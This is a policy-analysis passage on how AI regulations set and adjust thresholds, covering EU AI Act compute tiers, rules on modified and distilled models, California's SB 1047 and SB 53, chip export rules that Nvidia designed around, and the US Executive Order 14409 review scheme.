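The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission also changed its first proposal for the lower tier's indicative threshold, settling on 10^23 FLOP, because the example models below that figure came from academics and non-profits. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

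For a commercial lab, the research exclusion is narrower than it looks. The Commission expects a provider that plans to release an upper-tier model to notify it and manage the risks during development. A model that only its developer uses can also count as on the market if the developer needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a bank trained itself and used to decide on loans would probably count.

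The EU's rules may well not cover a model that only helps its developer's own researchers and that the developer never intends to release. Such a model could still be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. California's law leaves a smaller gap because it applies from the start of training and requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

Developers can also avoid the EU's rules by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small app maker could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

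### Models similar to safe ones

Signatories to the Code can apply lighter requirements to a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. They make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on manipulation risk but not on cyberattack risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model, as the Code assumes it does if it developed that model, and have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

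The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the signatory may disregard increases too small to matter. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

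A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators, before or after release. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), its developer also does not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. METR's example framework also drops the six-monthly reassessment if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already tested thoroughly. It is less convincing when the reference model qualifies because of its release date. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all available before July 2025, so each company could use its own model as a reference even though that model had never gone through the Code's full assessment. The comparison also relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss a dangerous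 skill.

Small increases could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. Ten successive gains of 2% would raise a score by 22%. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation has not.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. Six months is a long time if the reference model lost its status because someone found it dangerous, though the developer must still keep its own model's risks acceptable in the meantime.

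The Code also excuses signatories from outside evaluation if they search for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

### When a modified model counts as new

If the original provider keeps developing a model after the large pre-training run, the Commission considers it the same model, so the provider can't escape its duties by renaming a fine-tuned version. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

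A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the compute threshold for that model's tier. The table applies both rules to two imaginary models.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the compute | Fallback if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier, 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Upper tier, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

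Suppose a company trains the lower-tier model further on medical texts. If this takes 10^24 FLOP, or a sixth of the original compute, the company does not become a provider. If it takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes one, but it only has to document its changes and cover its own training data in the copyright policy and summary. If it made an equally large change to the upper-tier model, it would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties.

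Under the fallback, a developer that keeps its training compute secret can create legal duties for its customers. For example, a company that modifies the upper-tier model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP uses only a twelfth of the original compute, but it would still count as a provider if it couldn't find out or estimate the original figure.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little compute, which is the larger problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047, raised this objection to the bill's threshold for fine-tuned models, 3 × 10^25 operations. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute, much like the EU's rule.

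According to a leak that the committee cited but warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion is more than 20 million times that amount. Someone could therefore train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests without coming near the EU's one-third threshold.

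The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It reasons that the original provider can't foresee how a change above the threshold will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should allow for smaller changes in its risk assessment, which is reasonable for an open model that anyone can fine-tune. But once the parameters are public, the provider has little control over what others do with them.

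California's SB 53, which has no one-third rule, adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training compute. But it defines a frontier developer by how much compute that developer has used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model with 10^24 operations is probably not a frontier developer.

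Splitting training between two companies can also leave neither responsible. Suppose one pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. In the EU, two companies could split a training run around 10^25 FLOP in the same way, because the second would have used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if its changes were significant, since the one-third criterion is only an indication.

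### Distilled models

In distillation, a company trains a student model on a larger model's answers. The larger model stays unchanged and the student starts with its own parameters, so rules on fine-tuning may not apply to the student. New York's original RAISE Act dealt with this by naming distilled models in its definition, but the 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's, which doesn't mention them.

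Naming one technique for deriving a small model from a large one would have left out others. The Center for Data Innovation lists several more, including quantisation, which stores the parameters with less precision, and pruning, which removes some of them. California's phrase "other material modifications" probably covers a pruned model, because such a model keeps part of the original, but it fits a student model much less well.

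Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled model's status may depend on who trained it. The Commission mentions distillation when explaining why it interprets "model" broadly, so if a provider distils its own upper-tier model, the student may count as part of the same model. If a competitor trains an identical student on the same answers from that model, the competitor adds only the compute used to generate those answers to the student's own.

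The competitor could avoid counting even that by publishing the answers. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because people may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This is sensible for developers who collect text from the web, much of which now comes from AI, but it also lets a developer lower its official compute by posting its own training data online.

### The exemption California removed

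SB 1047 originally let developers exempt themselves from the bill's main duties through a "limited duty exemption". The developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone kill large numbers of people. The assurance had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications to the model. The developer certified this itself, before training the model.

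The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "catch-22", because a developer could find out whether a model was harmless only by training it, but had to decide before training began. The Chamber concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether, which went too far, since a developer without the exemption could still have trained its model under the main duties. But the exemption would have favoured developers willing to make confident claims about models they hadn't yet trained.

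In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption and requiring every developer of a covered model to carry out a basic risk assessment. It repeated the complaint about timing and added that a bill treating models above a compute threshold as inherently risky should not exempt some of them completely.

The EU also lets developers use forecasts to argue for a lower tier, but the Commission decides. Providers who use the Article 6(3) exception for high-risk systems assess themselves, but they have an existing system to examine. California's exemption let developers certify their own forecasts and avoid nearly every duty, which made it unusually easy to misuse.

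### Chips built to fit under a threshold

The clearest case of a company designing around a threshold in AI comes from hardware. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

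Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the same processing performance but slower connections, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

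The new chips complied with the rule as written. Slower connections are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly compensate with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a criterion. Under the new rule, a chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence no matter how slowly it exchanged data, so both the A800 and the H800 were covered. The department also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling many small, powerful chips instead of one large one.

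Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its processing performance was about 2,370, just under another of the new rule's thresholds, 2,400. The rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20's fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it covered a chip only if the chip met both conditions. Nvidia had to change only one feature, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. DJI made its drones less dangerous by making them lighter, but Nvidia's change left most of what worried the government in place.

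### Have AI developers done the same?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer cutting a training run, limiting its revenue or weakening a model to stay below a legal threshold. Tesla kept its driving software at level 2, but that threshold concerns who is responsible for driving. Anthropic changed thresholds in its own policy, which a company can't do with a law.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. The laws are new, and the largest developers' revenue is so far above the threshold that they are unlikely to get below it. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use less compute, such as running out of money, so a company that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations isn't necessarily avoiding California's law.

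Estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show whether AI models cluster just below a threshold, the pattern economists look for in incomes near a tax bracket. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For an estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that error gives a range from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so a cluster just below 10^26 would be spread across both sides of the threshold. Regulators would probably need developers' own records to detect avoidance.

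### Drafting against avoidance

SB 53 counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid a revenue threshold by splitting up the company. But affiliation normally depends on control, so a start-up may not have to count the revenue of a rich investor with a minority stake. Legislators could also count all the compute that went into a model, whoever paid for it. This would cover two companies that split a training run, but each would need the other's compute figures to know its own duties.

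An anti-avoidance clause is broader and lets a court judge an arrangement by its purpose rather than its form. SB 1047 would have directed courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability, and where a structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. A similar clause could cover training runs that developers had designed mainly to stay below a threshold. But purpose is hard to prove, and a developer that had saved 5% of its compute through better engineering could worry about having to justify this in court.

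Functional definitions classify a company or model by what it does rather than by its label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found two places where SB 1047 needed one. The bill excluded computing clusters from its definition of a developer, so the committee asked whether OpenAI could avoid the bill's requirements by buying the cluster on which it trained its models. The bill also exempted most copies of a model regardless of who owned them, so a developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee proposed defining a developer as whoever trains the model, and making developers responsible for copies as well as originals.

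These changes made the bill clearer, but functional definitions can also make a law harder to apply. A company can calculate whether it has used a third of the original compute, but two laboratories might reasonably disagree about whether it has made a "significant change" to a model's capabilities.

Using several criteria makes a rule harder to avoid only if meeting any one of them is enough to be covered. The 2022 chip rule required meeting two at once, as did the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. If either criterion is enough, a company has to stay below both to avoid the rule, but applying the rule requires more measurements.

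Combining a numerical threshold with a functional test, as the EU does for modified models, seems better than relying on either alone. Most companies can use the threshold to tell whether a rule applies to them, and the Commission can still act if a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model much more dangerous. But a company below the threshold can never be certain that the rule doesn't apply to it. Regulators could make this fairer by penalising such a company only for what it does after being told that the rule applies.

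## Who decides which tier applies, and who can change the threshold?

When the Commission puts a model trained with less than 10^25 operations into the upper tier, an official has assessed that particular model. In other schemes, the developer makes the judgement, or a published rule lets anyone work out the tier. The method affects how early a company knows its duties and who can catch a mistake.

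### The developer, a public rule or an official

A developer knows its own model best and can test it months before anyone else sees it. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra was Critical, and the provider of a hiring tool decides whether the Article 6(3) exception applies. But the developer also bears the burden of a higher tier. According to the European Commission, the EU's Code of Practice is meant to strengthen internal checks by requiring signatories to give the staff responsible for risk enough people, money, information and computing power.

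An outside auditor can check the developer's work. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a one-page accord under which each company would run its own safety controls and have an outside auditor assess them. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, doesn't name the auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test.

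Auditors also want to be hired again, and a METR employee told California senators in October that they face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel advising Governor Newsom suggested in November that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead. The panel also wanted the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

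It matters less who applies a public threshold, such as 250 grams or 10^26 operations, because anyone with the same figures should get the same answer. But the threshold covers only the factors its drafters chose, and companies can design products to avoid it, as Nvidia did with its chips.

An official who decides which tier applies can consider all the evidence, including secret intelligence about attackers, and a company can't escape that judgement by cutting a training run by 5%. However, the company may be unable to predict the decision, and the official could favour some companies over others. Good procedure reduces both problems. When the European Commission designates a model, for example, it uses published criteria, and the company has a right to a reassessment. The scheme the US government set up in June 2026 has far less procedure.

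### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect sensitive government networks. The scheme has four steps:

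1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.
4. If the model meets the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners.

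Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a designation.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but couldn't hack would fall outside the scheme. Access is also tied to release, so the order doesn't seem to provide for access to models that developers keep for their own use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

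The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch errors, and proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch technical errors, though they might hesitate to oppose a result the department wanted.

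### An unpublished framework and a 19-day shutdown

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they had met the deadline but that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

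Outsiders can learn a little from how the government has treated particular models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations have early access to models, but the government has published no criteria for choosing these organisations.

The government went further with Anthropic, requiring it in June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, which the Congressional Research Service describes as having advanced cyber capabilities. De Mooy writes that the government used an export control order and that the shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models lasted 19 days. Customers lost an important supplier without warning. The government had published neither criteria for such a shutdown nor a route to reinstatement, so other developers can learn little from the episode about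 how to avoid or end one.

The shutdown also makes the framework look less voluntary. An executive order can't create new duties for companies unless a law already gives the president that power, but export control law evidently gave the government a way to stop a model, and a developer has to consider this before declining a review. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported similar doubts in July, and De Mooy thinks developers have probably cooperated because resisting would be worse for them.

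Newsom's panel would let California officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Companies would know this condition in advance, but officials would still have to judge what counts as dangerous.

### Should the threshold be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer show what the models can do elsewhere. Attackers might also learn from published hacking tests which weaknesses the government worries about most.

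Keeping the threshold secret is a separate matter from keeping the questions secret. A secret threshold is harder to design around, since Nvidia could fit its chips to the export rules only because the limits were public. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't prepare the right safeguards before its model crosses it, and allowing that early preparation is one of the main purposes of tiers.

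De Mooy argues for publication by comparing it to export controls. For decades, the US government has published thresholds such as key lengths for encryption and performance limits for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could look up their obligations without learning how the government tested products. For AI, she would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides. Developers could use a public screen based on compute or capability to see whether to expect a review, while the detailed tests would stay secret.

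The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read the length of an encryption key in a product's specification, but has to test a model to discover its hacking ability. If the government announced that it would review any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, developers would know what to test for. Their results might differ from the NSA's, but a published threshold would still be far more useful to them than one they can't see.

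De Mooy also wants a time limit on reviews, written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. If time ran out, the developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. A review could then not delay a release indefinitely, and officials would have to say publicly which law they were using. The public would also get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would not reveal any test questions.

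### Changing the EU threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute thresholds by delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the provision as a duty to update the thresholds when necessary, as well as a power.

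In January 2025, France wanted the threshold updated by 2 August, when the upper-tier duties were to start, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a threshold of 10^26 operations. On Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025, this would have reduced the number of models above the threshold from 33 to 2.

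In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi found that by April the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Center for Data Innovation compared frontier AI laws in late August, and the Commission doesn't appear to have amended it since.

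Part of the difficulty may be that the EU AI Act gives grounds for moving the threshold in either direction. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it, which points to a lower threshold. But the Act also compares models with the most advanced ones, which points to a higher one. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, but a regulator still has to decide how much capability is enough.

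The governments' wish to protect their own companies is a weak reason for choosing 10^26. Evidence that models between the two figures are harmless would be a better reason, and the Commission could look for it in the evaluations that upper-tier providers already must run.

### California's criteria for a good definition

California's legislators kept the power to change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. It took comments on the three definitions until June 2026.

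Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the department to listen to researchers, companies, the open-source community and public bodies, and to consider four properties of a definition. The table applies these properties to SB 53's two thresholds and to a hypothetical capability threshold, the ability to solve eight-hour hacking challenges.

| Criterion | Compute: 10^26 operations | Revenue: $500 million | Capability: eight-hour challenges |
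|---|---|---|---|
| A developer knows early whether it is covered | Usually, from its training plan | Yes for this year, but next year's tier depends on this year's sales | Only a forecast before training, but testable before deployment |
| The definition is simple to apply | One total, with disputes over what to count | Yes, since companies already keep accounts | No, because it needs rules on prompting, cheating and success rates |
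| Outsiders can check it | With a cloud company's records; otherwise only roughly | With audited accounts, if the company shares them | Only with access to the model, which few have before release |
| It matches federal rules | The FRONTIER Act bill uses the same figure, but it isn't law | The June draft of the federal bill used the same figure, but it isn't law | Executive Order 14409 uses capability, but the threshold is classified |

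Revenue meets the four criteria best overall, although it is the weakest indicator of danger. All four concern how easy a definition is to use, and a threshold unrelated to danger could pass the first three. The department therefore needs to give real weight to the statute's other instruction, that the definitions reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

The criterion on federal rules is also hard to apply at the moment. The department must align with a definition in a federal law or regulation if that definition is consistent with SB 53's purposes. An executive order probably doesn't count as either, and California would struggle to adopt a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

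The statute also describes what each definition should cover. A frontier model should be "at the frontier", which could justify raising the compute threshold as more models pass 10^26. Large frontier developers should be "well-resourced", but the revenue test misses start-ups that have ample money from investors and little revenue. The department could recommend also counting a company's funding or compute spending.

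Changing one threshold may have less effect than it seems, because most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer meets both (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Halving the compute threshold would therefore subject a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue only to the basic duties. But raising it tenfold could exempt even the richest companies from the law.

SB 53's definitions are narrower than those the state's own expert group had in mind. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report favoured thresholds that combine several factors, such as benchmark results and the number of commercial users, and that regulators can update as the technology changes.

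### Could a federal agency keep the definition current?

The Center for Data Innovation would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre for testing AI models, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, in consultation with companies, and to revise it regularly. CAISI seems to have changed its name since, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

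An agency that tests models itself is well placed to notice when a definition no longer fits, and it could change the definition faster than a legislature could. If California's Department of Technology recommended a change in January 2027 and legislators passed it that year, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. By then, developers might need much less compute to reach the same capability.

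But the Center for Data Innovation wants to define the category by dangerous capabilities and also keep it fairly small, and these aims may conflict. If 200 models could help someone attack a power grid, a definition based on that capability would have to cover all 200. Keeping the category small would mean raising the threshold until it excluded some of them.

De Mooy writes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Without those assessments, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a new definition was better than the old one. Congress would also have to decide how CAISI's definition should relate to the NSA's, since the two could put the same model in different tiers.

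### How often should a threshold change?

Stable thresholds let companies plan. Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations when a state lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. The developer now has duties it couldn't have planned for when it reserved the chips. Companies can also lobby over each revision, and those closest to the threshold have the most to gain.

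In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation values the clear and narrow scope of California's thresholds, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better. It notes that the law's reporting requirements are meant to give legislators the information they need to improve the rules later. That is a reason to wait for some of those reports before changing the rules.

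In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They describe choosing which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. They also want California to prepare for AI that automates AI research, which could make a definition out of date much faster than a yearly review can correct it.

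Treating increases and decreases in a threshold differently would help. Raising a threshold only removes duties, so the change can take effect at once if good evidence supports it. Lowering one adds duties, so the change should normally apply only to training runs that begin several months later. If a model proves dangerous in the meantime, a regulator can designate that model, as the Commission can in the EU, without changing the rule for everyone else.
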